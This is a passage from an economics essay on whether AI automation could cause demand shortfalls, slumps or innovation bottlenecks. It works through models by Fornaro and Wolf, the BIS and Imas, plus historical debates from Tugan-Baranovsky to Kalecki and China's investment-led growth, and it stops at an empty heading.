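A central bank that wants the boom faces two obstacles. The first is inflation, surprisingly, since higher productivity usually lowers firms' costs. In the first year of the example, J rises halfway, to 0.415, but firms have no additional machines yet. At full employment, output rises by only 0.3 per cent while labour's share falls from 60 to 58.5 per cent, so real wages have to fall by about 2 per cent. Since money wages do not fall, prices have to rise by about 2 per cent. If the central bank prevented this price rise, about 4 per cent of workers would be out of work in the first year. Inflation later falls slightly below target as new machines raise real wages.

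The second obstacle comes after the investment boom, when workers' smaller share of income weakens consumption and so lowers the natural rate of interest. The 4.7 per cent in the table is the return on machines, but central banks set the rate on safe, easily sold assets. Fornaro and Wolf put that rate at 0.5 per cent at the start, 5 percentage points below the return on machines. To keep everybody in work, it would have to fall to about −0.35 per cent. If it cannot go below zero, output ends up only about 2 per cent above its original level instead of 10 per cent.

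At this lower bound, the interest rate is fixed again, and capital income is now fixed at about 44. Any further automation then lowers output. For example, if J rose to 0.5, output would fall to 44/0.5 = 88.

In 2026, central banks were closer to facing the first obstacle than the second. In the BIS bulletin *AI and the global economy*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) report that investment in AI and the rising share prices of AI firms are supporting demand, and that AI may raise inflation before lowering it. However, they attribute the pressure on prices mainly to strong spending and expensive equipment, whereas Fornaro and Wolf attribute it to falling real wages. Inflation during the investment boom is therefore not evidence for Fornaro and Wolf's mechanism.

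Aldasoro and colleagues also warn that AI may shift the natural rates of interest and unemployment, which central banks cannot observe. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, setting the interest rate 0.35 percentage points too high lowers output by about 7 per cent in the long run, and estimates of the natural rate are usually less precise than that. If the economy were that sensitive, a central bank could easily cause a slump by mistake. But it would see unemployment rising and could cut rates, as long as they were above zero.

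### Subsidies for employment

Fornaro and Wolf recommend that governments support monetary policy by paying part of firms' wage costs, with money from a tax on capital owners. The subsidy raises workers' income and therefore their spending, and it holds down inflation by reducing firms' costs. Cutting taxes on labour would have much the same effect.

In a slump, the subsidy also encourages investment, because firms expect to sell more. At full employment it discourages investment, because the central bank has to raise interest rates to offset workers' extra consumption. A subsidy that is useful late in the transition could therefore slow the investment boom if the government introduced it too early.

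Because the model's multiplier is so large, a small subsidy can restore full employment. With the interest rate fixed at 5.5 per cent, the subsidy would need to be about 2 per cent of wages and would cost 1.2 per cent of GDP. Output would then be nearly 7 per cent above its original level instead of 7 per cent below it. The low cost of the subsidy is as uncertain as the depth of the slump, because both depend on the multiplier.

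Employment subsidies also work only while firms still have substantial wage bills. If labour's share fell to 5 per cent, the government would have to pay 92 per cent of every wage to bring workers' share of income back to 60 per cent. Labour would then be so cheap for firms that many would replace their machines with people, undoing the automation. An economy with so little paid work would need direct transfers to households instead.

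### Why firms automate even if they all lose

Most of the sales lost through one firm's layoffs are other firms' sales. This demand externality makes it hard for firms to avoid a slump themselves, even though they are the ones losing customers.

Suppose ten firms sell to one another's workers. Each can replace a worker who costs 50 with AI that costs 20, saving 30. The worker used to spend 40 on the ten firms' products, or 4 at each firm. A firm that replaces one worker is therefore 26 better off, while the other nine together lose 36. If all ten firms do the same, each saves 30 but loses sales of 40, so each is 10 worse off. A firm that held back would still lose 36 from its rivals' layoffs and would also give up the gain of 26.

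Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas build a model around this problem. Each of N firms chooses the share α of its tasks to automate, and every further task is harder to automate than the last. If s is the saving per task, ℓ the spending lost to all firms together, and k the rate at which the cost of automating rises, firms choose

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

The firms' joint profit would be highest if they automated a share (s − ℓ)/k of tasks. In one numerical example with seven firms, AI costs 30 per cent of a wage and k is 1. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their pay. Firms then automate 65 per cent of tasks, although 35 per cent would be most profitable for them as a group.

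The problem gets worse with more firms, because each bears a smaller share of the lost spending. More productive AI also makes it worse, because each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals by automating faster, but these gains cancel out when all firms do it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. With ten firms, the right tax is 36 per worker replaced, equal to the loss to the other nine. A firm that replaced a worker would then lose 10 instead of gaining 26. A universal basic income would raise sales but leave the gain at 26. A 40 per cent tax on profits would reduce the gain to 15.6, so firms would still automate. An agreement among the firms would fail because each would profit by breaking it.

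Retraining and wage insurance help by reducing the income workers lose. If displaced workers recovered all their pay, the externality would disappear, and if they found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that in past episodes displaced workers usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. Giving workers shares in firms helps only slightly. In the seven-firm example, automation would fall from 65 to 61 per cent even if workers received all the profits.

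The externality is real, but the model is weak evidence for a slump. In its basic version, AI does as much work as the person it replaces, so output doesn't change. When spending falls, prices fall rather than output, and the remaining customers get the same goods for less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate losses in money income, and they acknowledge that this measure understates the real gains when AI is more productive than the person it replaces.

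The model also has no central bank. If monetary policy kept total spending constant, one firm's layoffs would not reduce the combined sales of the others. The choice of remedy affects output, because a tax prevents some automation while support for spending lets it continue. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, a tax that stopped the advance would keep output at 100, but a policy that kept everyone employed would raise it to 110.

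### When a temporary policy is enough

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, automation is profitable for a firm whatever other firms do, so the tax has to stay in place as long as displaced workers lose income. It can shrink, however, as more of them find comparable work. Banerjee and Wang (2026) reach a different conclusion in *The Reverse Big Push* because they assume that firms earn more on each sale if they keep human specialists.

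Suppose a law office with a team keeps 70 cents of every dollar of sales after paying for AI, and an office without one keeps 50 cents. If the team costs 30 a year, it pays for itself only when sales exceed 150. When every firm in the region keeps its team, local incomes support sales of 170 per firm, and each firm earns 0.7 × 170 − 30 = 89. When they all automate, more money leaves the region to pay the AI supplier, sales fall to 125, and profits fall to 62.5. If only one firm rehired its team, it would earn just 57.5, so no firm has a reason to rehire on its own.

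Both outcomes can last, and which one occurs may depend on what firms expect. Banerjee and Wang show that the government could support a return to the better one by transferring money from automated firms to firms with teams. This costs the public nothing and can end once firms have rebuilt their teams, although firms may also need to be convinced that others will rebuild theirs.

The argument applies to a region or country that buys its AI from elsewhere and cannot set its own interest rate. It applies much less to the world economy, where the supplier's income stays in the economy and somebody can spend it. Even in a single region, the result holds only if teams with AI earn higher margins than AI alone, which may stop being true as AI improves.

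### Could AI make an economy shrink?

CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) presents the popular version of the argument as a fictional memo dated June 2028, in which layoffs and weak spending reinforce each other until American unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent.

Economists quickly raised objections. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, points out that when a software company loses revenue, its customers' costs fall. Shearing (2026), in *On that AI “doom loop”*, accepts that demand could fall if a few technology firms made very large profits and saved them, but argues that governments could tax the profits and spend the money.

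Analysts at the financial firm Citadel, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026), say a lasting fall in demand would require much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour and unlimited growth in computing power, with hardly any extra investment and no response from governments. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since in Fornaro and Wolf's example capital's share of income rises by only three percentage points, and a slump follows because policy does not respond.

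Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, examines a more extreme case, in which labour's share falls from 60 to 5 per cent. In the simplest version, there is no investment, and firms produce only what consumers buy:

Y = B / (1 − m)

B is the consumption that does not depend on current income, and m is the average marginal propensity to consume, weighted by workers' and owners' shares of income. Workers spend 90 per cent of extra income and owners 20 per cent, so m is 0.62 at first. With B at 38, GDP is 100. When labour's share falls to 5 per cent, m falls to 0.235. Prices fall by 30 per cent, but people already have enough of many goods, so B rises only to 40. GDP drops to about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

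Imas then adds investment, initially 15 per cent of output. To keep output at 100, investment would have to rise to more than 50. A large enough fall in interest rates might raise it that far, but Imas assumes that rates reach a floor first. Firms that expect few customers do not build new machines, and output falls to about 37.

Imas also discusses a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the economy shrinks for the opposite reason, because people save too little. Young people save part of their wages for retirement, and these savings pay for the economy's machines. As software lasts longer, firms need fewer programmers. Wages fall, and so do saving and investment. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent and later falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting level, with 65 per cent less capital. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently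 better off. Encouraging people to spend more would therefore make matters worse in this model.

Asked whether advanced AI will make growth negative, Imas answers "Probably not," partly because labour's share would have to fall very far and people are likely to keep an advantage in some work. The equation does not support the claim about labour's share when B barely rises. With B at 40, GDP falls once labour's share drops below 57 per cent. For labour's share to reach 5 per cent without GDP falling, B would have to double, to about 77.

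The other reasons are stronger. People have repeatedly found new things to want, from air conditioning to video games, and owners could spend their income on new products or invest in making them. Governments would probably also act before most people lost their income. Imas therefore expects weak demand to slow growth from AI rather than reverse it.

Imas favours a sovereign wealth fund that pays dividends to all citizens and bars them from selling their stakes. The dividends would support spending without taxing AI companies, which might discourage investment. But the fund would first have to acquire its assets. Alaska built its fund from oil revenue, and a government without similar income would need taxes, borrowing or a share in new companies.

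### From a slump to slower growth

None of these models of weak demand shows that long-run growth with AI must be low. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, output settles at a constant level in both the slump (93) and the boom (110). That gap is large, but a gap that stays the same percentage of output does not lower the growth rate.

Continuing automation could widen the gap every year. With the interest rate fixed, output in the example is 40/J, so it would fall from 100 to 40 as machines took over all the work. If that took thirty years, output would shrink by about 3 per cent a year, however fast AI improved. But no central bank would deliberately hold the real interest rate fixed through three decades of rising unemployment. A long decline would require interest rates to be at their lower bound and governments to do nothing in response.

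Interest rates are unlikely to reach the lower bound if people expect explosive growth. By the Euler equation, if ρ is 1 per cent and η is 2, households plan to increase their consumption by 30 per cent a year only if the real interest rate is 61 per cent. At lower rates, they would want to spend more now. Owners who value wealth for its own sake would accept a lower return, but faster expected growth would still make them spend more. Fornaro and Wolf themselves note that AI could raise demand if it increased the economy's long-run growth rate.

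The risk of a spending shortfall is greater if AI moves income away from workers without producing much growth. Spending then weakens while people have little reason to expect higher incomes, and the natural rate of interest can fall below zero. Weak demand could therefore turn modest growth from AI into stagnation, but it is a much less convincing reason to think explosive growth could not start.

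A long slump could still damage later growth. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, investment is 29 in the slump and 36 in the boom, so the slump leaves the economy with fewer machines and lower potential output, even if everyone returns to work. Their earlier paper, *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (2021), found in a model that firms may respond to long periods of weak demand by investing less and using more labour instead of machines. Unemployment could then look normal while productivity stayed low. If innovation also depended on profits, the economy could enter a stagnation trap.

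Consumption can also fall without weak demand. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy with flexible prices, where everything produced is sold. In this model, automation can still lower long-run consumption and capital if it makes old equipment obsolete, pushes people into less skilled work and sends much of the profit to owners outside the economy. It raises both when productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader.

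Bayraktar's pessimistic case is a stress test in which automation roughly triples the rate at which capital wears out, so it is weak evidence about what is likely. But it shows that people might not gain from AI even at full employment, and that lower interest rates would not fix every harmful kind of automation.

How far policy can prevent a shortfall also depends on how much income must be transferred. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, 1.2 per cent of GDP is enough. In Imas's first example, keeping GDP at 100 after labour's share falls to 5 per cent would require a transfer from owners to workers of about 52 per cent of GDP, more than most rich countries collect in total taxes. The economy could easily produce the goods workers would buy with the money, but governments would have to tax owners far more heavily than they do now or give workers a large share of the capital.

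## Shrinking consumer markets and the reward for innovation

Weak consumption could still limit growth even if a central bank keeps everyone in work and firms sell everything they produce. Firms may stop inventing and automating because they expect the market to be too small to repay the cost. Potential output then grows more slowly and actual output slows with it, so no gap opens between the two.

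Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the BIS, describes how AI could cause such a demand bottleneck. In Fornaro and Wolf's slump, firms invest less because they expect weak sales. In Rungcharoenkitkul's scenario, large-scale automation instead raises investment's share of output. Money that workers used to spend in shops goes into data centres and robots, so total spending holds up while consumer spending shrinks. The next innovation may then earn too little to be worth developing.

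### When an innovation repays its cost

Rungcharoenkitkul's model contains a free-entry condition. As in the standard model of product innovation, firms keep innovating until one more innovation would be worth only what it costs. The standard model has constant profits. If firms expect profits to change over time, an innovation is worth

V = π / (r + d − n)

Here π is the profit in the first year and r is the real interest rate. The profit shrinks at the rate d as rivals copy the innovation or replace it with something better, and it grows with the market at the rate n.

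In the earlier example of automated wills, suppose the company's development cost is 100 and its first-year profit would be 12. The interest rate and d are both 5 per cent.

| Market growth per year | Value of the innovation | Highest interest rate at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 171 | 10% |
| 0% | 120 | 7% |
| −3% | 92 | 4% |

First-year sales are the same in all three rows, but in the last row the company drops the project because it expects fewer people to be able to afford a will later.

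The right-hand column shows why a bottleneck lowers the natural rate of interest, or r-star. If the market shrinks by 3 per cent a year, nobody will borrow at 5 per cent to automate wills, but the project becomes worthwhile again at 4 per cent. Lower interest rates therefore ease a bottleneck. If r-star fell below the lowest rate the central bank could set, the economy would also fall into a slump.

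The reward for innovation can shrink even when total consumer spending rises. Suppose an economy produces 100, and households consume 77 of it, spread evenly over 100 products. Later the economy produces 200 and has 200 products, but households consume only 45 per cent of output, or 90. Consumer spending has risen by 17 per cent, yet average sales per product have fallen from 0.77 to 0.45. If a new product costs as much to develop as before, fewer will be worth developing.

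### Four scenarios from the BIS

The BIS used Rungcharoenkitkul's model for the simulations in its 2026 annual report. In the model, production consists of tasks, and AI capital can take over a rising share of them. Workers and capital owners form separate types of household with different marginal propensities to consume. The simulations vary how much of the work AI can automate and how far innovation relies on consumer demand. The BIS took standard values from earlier research for the trend in productivity, firms' markups over cost, the turnover of products and how long innovators' profits last. It matched the starting labour share and r-star to data and established estimates.

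| Scenario | Growth | Labour share | r-star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Falls less than in the bottleneck, if at all | Stays at its level before AI |
| Bounded boost | Rises permanently by a fixed margin | Falls less than in the bottleneck, if at all | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Falls substantially, but less than with transformative AI | Rises, then falls below its level before AI |

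In the first scenario, people remain the input that limits production. The BIS points out that a permanent shift in trend growth like the bounded boost has not happened since the Industrial Revolution. The third scenario is the explosive growth that Trammell and Korinek describe, but the scale of the BIS's growth chart, which runs to 2060, ends at 5 per cent a year. The usual threshold for explosive growth is 30 per cent.

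Once automation stalls, growth in the bottleneck ends up below 2 per cent instead of returning to it, likely because the reward for innovation also drives ordinary growth. When consumption is a smaller part of the economy, inventions that would have paid for themselves before AI no longer do.

The BIS's summary of the mechanism, that "every displaced worker is also a lost consumer", is too strong. A translator who loses a job to AI and becomes a driver still buys things, though perhaps fewer of them.

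In both the bottleneck and explosive-growth scenarios, growth and r-star rise at first while the labour share falls, so a few years of fast growth would be weak evidence that demand was keeping up. Central banks would face the same difficulty, because medium-term inflationary pressure moves in the same direction as r-star. They might raise interest rates to contain a boom and later find that weak demand was pulling inflation down.

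### Where explosive growth turns into a bottleneck

AI can automate a great deal of work in both scenarios, so the main difference is how far innovators' profits depend on consumers. The annual report gives no value at which one scenario turns into the other. The example of the wills can show how such a dividing line arises. At a stable market size, the project is worth 120 and costs 100. Suppose consumption falls from 77 to 45 per cent of output, and that the part of profits that depends on consumers falls in proportion, by 42 per cent:

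| Part of profits that depends on consumers | Value of the innovation |
|---|---|
| 20% | 110 |
| 50% | 95 |
| 100% | 70 |

The project stops being worthwhile once consumers account for more than about 40 per cent of profits. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate, and small changes in the assumptions shift it considerably. If the project cost 90 instead of 100, the threshold would rise to 60 per cent. If profits eroded by 7 per cent a year instead of 5, the project would only just break even without any fall in consumption, so any dependence on consumers would make it unprofitable once consumption fell.

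The BIS acknowledges that the outcome for r-star depends on three numbers that nobody knows yet: how much AI profits and innovation rely on consumer demand, how quickly competition among AI firms erodes their margins, and how fast AI products and infrastructure become obsolete. The last two correspond closely to values that the BIS took from earlier research, but those values describe ordinary products, and AI models may lose their lead much sooner than a drug or a car. The simulations therefore show that a bottleneck is possible, but not that it is more likely than explosive growth, and the BIS assigns no probabilities to the four scenarios.

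Demand becomes a bottleneck only if wages also fall far enough. In Jones and Tonetti's model, weak links hold back output but also protect wages, so workers keep buying. The consumer market becomes small only when machines can do nearly everything, and by then weak links no longer limit supply. One should not simply add the supply and demand limits together, because each is strongest when the other is weak.

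### Does invention follow the market?

The idea that inventors follow demand is much older than AI. The economist Jacob Schmookler tested it in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) by counting American patents on equipment for industries such as railways. Patents rose and fell with the industries' spending on equipment, usually with a delay. Schmookler also noticed that patents on horseshoes, a very old product, kept increasing during the nineteenth century and declined once engines began to replace horses. The decline presumably came from the loss of customers rather than a lack of ideas.

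Nathan Rosenberg objected in 1974 that demand cannot explain when an invention arrives. People wanted cures for infections for thousands of years, but nobody could supply them until scientists understood bacteria. Schmookler's evidence also fits the BIS scenario less well than it first appears. Railway companies bought the railway equipment, so the patents followed business investment, which rises in Rungcharoenkitkul's account of automation.

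Medicines provide a closer test, because their sales depend on households' needs and incomes. But a good new drug creates its own market, so large sales may be the result of innovation instead of its cause. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn solved this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) by using changes in the age of the American population. Between 1970 and 2000, the baby boomers aged out of the market for some drugs and into the market for others. Drug companies could foresee this shift but had not caused it.

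Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1 per cent larger potential market led to about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2015), Pierre Dubois and colleagues used newer data from many countries and estimated an increase of only 0.23 per cent.

These estimates imply very different effects of AI on innovation. In the earlier worked example, moving 10 points of national income from workers to owners cuts consumption from 77 to 72.5 per cent of output, a fall of about 6 per cent. If all innovation responded to market size as drugs did in Acemoglu and Linn's study, the economy would produce about 21 per cent fewer new products. With the estimate of Dubois and colleagues, it would produce 1.4 per cent fewer.

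The lower figure is probably the better guide, though neither study measures how total research responds when all consumer markets shrink together. When the market for one kind of drug shrinks, a company can move its chemists to another kind. Much of the effect that Acemoglu and Linn found may consist of such moves, which change the direction of research more than its total amount. If consumption fell everywhere, researchers would have no growing consumer market to move to, though they could still develop products for businesses or leave research.

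### A mass market or a few rich buyers

Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny linked market size to the distribution of income in *Income Distribution, Market Size, and Industrialization* (1989). In their model, a factory produces more cheaply than craftsmen do, but building it has a fixed cost, so it is profitable only if many people buy the same product. If a few landowners receive most of the income, they spend it on a wide variety of luxuries, and no single product sells in large enough numbers.

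Murphy and colleagues illustrated this with Colombia. A tobacco boom in the mid-nineteenth century enriched a few plantation owners and merchants, who bought imported luxuries, and little industry followed. The later coffee boom spread income among many small farmers, who bought simple manufactured goods, and Colombian factories grew to supply them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Murphy and colleagues for the same kind of link in their model of layoffs, where one firm's wages become another firm's sales.

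The Colombian case is suggestive, but the two booms were several decades apart and differed in more than who received the money. The theory applies to countries where trade is expensive, because elsewhere a manufacturer with poor neighbours could sell abroad. Exporting would help a single country whose workers lost income to AI, but it would not help if workers lost income across the world.

Inequality can also help innovation. Reto Foellmi and Josef Zweimüller, in *Income Distribution and Demand-Induced Innovations* (2006), modelled an economy in which richer households buy a wider range of goods. A new product can start as a luxury and reach everybody else later. Inequality reduces the number of early buyers but raises the price each will pay.

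Suppose a firm invents a home robot that costs almost nothing to produce, and sells it at one price to everyone. If there are 100 households with equal incomes, and each would pay 10, the firm can earn 1,000. Suppose instead that ten of the households receive most of the income. They already own everything else they want and would pay 150 each for a robot, while the others would pay only 4. The firm sells to the ten and earns 1,500, so inequality has increased the reward for inventing the robot.

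The result changes if the rich can hire a cleaner for 20 instead, because they will then pay no more than 20 for a robot. The firm now does best by selling to everybody at 4, which brings in 400. With equal incomes, it would still have earned 1,000. Foellmi and Zweimüller find more generally that inequality tends to encourage innovation when innovators are far more productive than traditional producers, and to discourage it when their advantage is small.

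Much AI competes with workers, as a cleaning robot competes with a cleaner. A firm will not pay more to automate a task than it would pay a person to do it. If automation elsewhere pushes down wages, the most that anybody will pay for the next piece of automation also falls, so the reward for developing it shrinks even if the buyer is rich. However, no worker offers a cheap alternative to a drug that slows ageing, and a few thousand wealthy patients could repay a large research budget. The demand bottleneck is therefore more plausible for automating badly paid work than for inventing new goods.

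### Customers who are not consumers

Innovators also sell to other firms and to governments. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas include such customers in their model as "autonomous demand", which comes from outside the sector or from capital income and does not fall when the sector lays people off. If autonomous demand makes up 60 of a sector's 100 in sales, sales cannot fall below 60 even if the sector's workers stop buying. The basic model holds the 60 constant, but in reality owners should spend more as their profits rise.

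Sales to firms still depend partly on consumers. Software that reduces waste at a bakery saves money in proportion to how much bread the bakery sells, so if customers buy half as much, the software is worth about half as much. Sales to a company that builds data centres do not depend on current consumer spending in the same way, but somebody must eventually want what the data centres produce. This does not settle whether machines that build more machines could provide that demand on their own.

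Some of the AI industry's revenue already comes from within the industry. The BIS describes "circular financing", in which chip makers and large cloud companies buy stakes in AI developers or in firms that rent out computing power, and these firms commit to buying chips or computing power for several years. It reports that a sizeable share of the sector's financing and expected revenue comes from such deals and from outsourcing data centres to companies that lease them back. This shows that AI firms can invest heavily before consumers pay them much. It is poor evidence that they could do without consumers for decades, because the investors behind these deals still expect customers outside the industry to pay eventually.

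Rivalry could also keep firms innovating when the free-entry condition implies they should stop. The BIS suggests that companies are spending so much partly because they believe only a few firms with the best technology will dominate. Suppose four firms each spend 40 in a race for a market worth 120. Each has a one in four chance of winning, so its expected prize is 30, and together they lose 40. A firm may still carry on if it overrates its chances, or if it has already spent 25 and would lose it all by withdrawing. Such a race could postpone a bottleneck for years, but it could also end abruptly. The BIS gives the examples of the railway mania of the 1840s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s, when investors put in more money than commercial returns could justify.

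Governments can also replace missing consumers by promising in advance to buy a product. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation promised 1.5 billion dollars to buy vaccines against pneumococcal disease. The disease kills many children in poor countries, but the market for a new vaccine there was small because families could not afford it. A government could make the same kind of promise to firms whose customers had lost their wages to AI. It would have to raise the money mainly from the owners of capital, so this remedy depends on the same taxes as transfers to households.

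### If inventing becomes cheap

A small market is enough to justify an invention that costs little. If AI reduced the cost of automating wills from 100 to 50, the project would be worthwhile even if consumption fell to 45 per cent of output and all the project's profits depended on consumers, because it would still be worth 70.

AI will reduce the cost of research more in some fields than in others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on research depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the remaining bottlenecks. Suppose AI makes its share of the tasks almost free and the other tasks cost as much as before. If its tasks account for half the cost of an invention, the invention becomes about 50 per cent cheaper. If they account for a tenth, the saving is only about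 10 per cent, however capable the AI is. Software is close to the first case, while a new drug may be closer to the second because patients have to take it for months or years before anyone knows whether it is safe.

Cheap research helps imitators too, and their products erode the innovator's profit. But in the wills example, with a stable market and a development cost of 50, the project at least breaks even as long as profits erode by no more than 19 per cent a year, nearly four times the original rate. If the market also shrinks by 3 per cent a year, the limit falls to 16 per cent.

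A single reduction in cost only delays a bottleneck, however. Under free entry, firms add products until sales per product are just large enough to repay the cost of developing one. If that cost halves, the market can support about twice as many products, and then innovation stalls again. With interest rates and the erosion of profits constant, the number of products grows at roughly this rate:

growth in products = growth of the market − growth in the cost of inventing

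If the consumer market shrinks by 3 per cent a year while the cost of inventing falls by 10 per cent a year, the number of products still grows by about 7 per cent a year. If the cost stays the same, firms stop adding products and may not replace the ones they withdraw.

A demand bottleneck is therefore most likely if AI becomes good at replacing workers but remains much less useful in research, because consumption would weaken while inventing stayed expensive. Explosive growth usually requires AI that keeps speeding up research, which would also keep lowering the costs that firms have to recover from a shrinking market. A bottleneck could still prevent explosive growth if firms lost their customers before AI had made research much cheaper.

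## Whether investment and machines can replace household consumption

A shrinking consumer market would matter less if firms could keep growing by selling to one another. When output rises, some kind of spending has to rise with it, but not necessarily household consumption. Suppose an economy produces 100 and households consume 70. If output grew by 30 per cent a year and consumption by only 2 per cent, output would be about 1,380 after ten years and consumption about 85. All other spending would have to grow from 30 to nearly 1,300. Since the world as a whole has no net exports, that increase would have to come from investment and government purchases.

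### Faster growth with less consumption

In a supply-driven model, this is no obstacle. Whatever households do not consume becomes new machines, so a low consumption share makes the economy grow faster. In a fully automated economy, growth is

g = sA − δ

where s is the share of output invested. As before, let A, the yearly output of a unit of capital, be 0.4 and δ, the rate at which capital wears out, be 0.05. If the economy invests 25 per cent of its output, it grows by 5 per cent a year. If it invests 75 per cent, it grows by 25 per cent.

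| Year | Output (25% invested) | Consumption | Output (75% invested) | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 25 |
| 5 | 128 | 96 | 305 | 76 |
| 10 | 163 | 122 | 931 | 233 |
| 15 | 208 | 156 | 2,842 | 711 |

The higher investment share initially cuts consumption to a third of its previous level, but consumption overtakes its old path after about six years. The economy would have to invest 87.5 per cent of its output to grow by 30 per cent a year. At this productivity, a high consumption share would rule out explosive growth even if every firm could sell all it produced.

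The result depends on full automation as much as on saving. If production still needs workers and the exponent on capital, α, is one third, tripling the investment share eventually raises output by only about 73 per cent, and growth then returns to its old rate. Consumption ends up permanently 42 per cent lower, because households' share of output falls from three quarters to one quarter and the higher output only partly makes up for it.

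### When saving becomes investment

Many models of automation assume that firms invest whatever people save. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026), for example, keeps output at its potential and treats investment as whatever remains after other spending. Wossnig warns that the results hold only under these assumptions. In a real economy, a new machine is bought only if someone expects it to earn more than the cost of financing it.

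With full automation, that expectation could be easy to meet. Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, gives the natural rate of interest in a rapidly growing machine economy as

r* = A − δ

In the example, machines earn 35 per cent a year, and this return does not fall as their number grows. At that return, the lower bound on interest rates would not constrain a central bank. Imas considers it unrealistic for investment to exceed half of output unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. Machines that earned 35 per cent would meet that condition.

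However, the 35 per cent return is measured in machines. If the price of machines falls by 20 per cent a year relative to the things people consume, an investor who starts with one machine has 1.35 machines after a year, each worth 80 per cent of the original price. Selling them to pay for consumption would give a return of only 8 per cent. The investor would lose money if the price fell by more than about 26 per cent. Korinek expects the price of machine-made goods to keep falling if AI serves people's interests, while human contact and other inputs that machines cannot supply become the bottleneck. Whether investment is worthwhile could therefore depend on whether the investor ultimately wants machines or something else.

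Investment-led growth may also need investors to be too optimistic at first. In *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026), AI moves income to capital owners, who save more as they grow richer. Their saving lowers the interest rate, and the lower rate can support an economy with far more capital. But the economy does not get there if investors value AI firms correctly while capital is still scarce. They have to stay too optimistic until there is enough capital for the process to sustain itself, and during that period investment demand raises the interest rate. Weak demand could therefore prevent investment-led growth that would sustain itself once under way.

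### Machines to build machines

Economists argued over a similar question more than a century ago. The Ukrainian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky started from Karl Marx's numerical schemes of how an economy reproduces itself, which separate industries that make producer goods, such as machines and coal, from those that make consumer goods. He concluded that sales could keep growing even while total consumption shrank. Workers would make machines and their own means of living, then use both to make more machines the next year, and this could continue indefinitely. Crises would occur only when industries grew out of proportion to one another.

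Investment can arithmetically replace household consumption. If consumption in the fully automated economy above falls from 60 to 55 to 50 in successive years and firms invest the rest of output, investment rises from 40 to 56 to 78. Output rises from 100 to 111 to 128, and all of it is sold.

In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Luxemburg replied that Tugan-Baranovsky's scheme was only arithmetic. Accumulation can continue indefinitely on paper, but Tugan-Baranovsky never asked whether real firms would behave like the scheme. Luxemburg agreed that machine-making grows faster than consumer industries, and attributed this to rising productivity, which would have the same effect under socialism. She also quoted the Marxist theorist Karl Kautsky, who pointed out that hundreds of firms may contribute to a single shirt, by growing cotton or making the rails and engines that carry it to port.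 A country that specialises in rails still depends on the sale of goods such as shirts, though it may seem independent of consumers.

Luxemburg thought that a capitalist economy could grow in the long run only by selling to buyers outside it, such as peasants, colonies and governments that ordered weapons. Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, answered that growing production itself enlarges the market, because capitalists earn more, additional workers receive wages and firms need more equipment. Full automation would remove the additional wages but leave the other two sources of demand.

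Kalecki (1971) argued in *Selected Essays on the Dynamics of the Capitalist Economy 1933-70* that firms can sell everything they produce at any level of consumption if investment is large enough. He thought Tugan-Baranovsky was wrong to assume that this does happen, because nothing in the theory explains why capitalists would keep investing that much. But Kalecki also rejected the claim that production must ultimately serve consumers. Capitalists seek profit, so making coal and steel in order to make more coal and steel is as reasonable for them as baking bread, if it is profitable.

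Kalecki also suggested that new technology could keep investment high without outside buyers, because firms that invest now expect an advantage over those that invested earlier. AI could have this effect for a long time if it keeps improving. But Kalecki added that investment prompted by innovation need not be large enough to employ all the available equipment, so investment-led growth is possible but not automatic.

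### China's investment-led growth

China is the largest modern case of growth led by investment. Between 2000 and 2010, household consumption fell from about 47 to about 35 per cent of GDP, while investment rose from roughly a third to nearly half. The economy still grew by about 10 per cent a year, fast enough that household consumption roughly doubled despite its falling share.

China sold much of its output abroad, which the world economy as a whole could not do. Its current account surplus, which is mainly exports minus imports, reached about 10 per cent of GDP in 2007. China also raised the return on investment by moving farm workers into factories and adopting technology that richer countries already had.

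China's growth later slowed to about 6 per cent in 2019 and about 5 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, although investment remained above 40 per cent of GDP. China invested about 4 yuan for every yuan it added to annual output in the 2000s, and about 8 by the mid-2020s. Debt roughly doubled relative to GDP between 2008 and 2023. Developers had built more homes than they could sell, and the property company Evergrande defaulted in 2021. Factories could also make more than customers would buy, and their prices fell for more than three years from October 2022.

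Weak consumption was only one cause of the slowdown, along with a shrinking workforce and fewer foreign technologies left to copy. Part of the slowdown is also what growth models predict when a country adds capital much faster than workers. Full automation would remove this part, because machines would no longer need people to operate them. But the unsold homes would still earn nothing, even if robots had built them almost for free.

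Kalecki asked why anybody would keep investing so much. In China, investment stayed high because state-owned banks lent on a huge scale and local governments had growth targets to meet. But private investors in AI can stop when they expect to lose money.

### Can AI firms be the customers?

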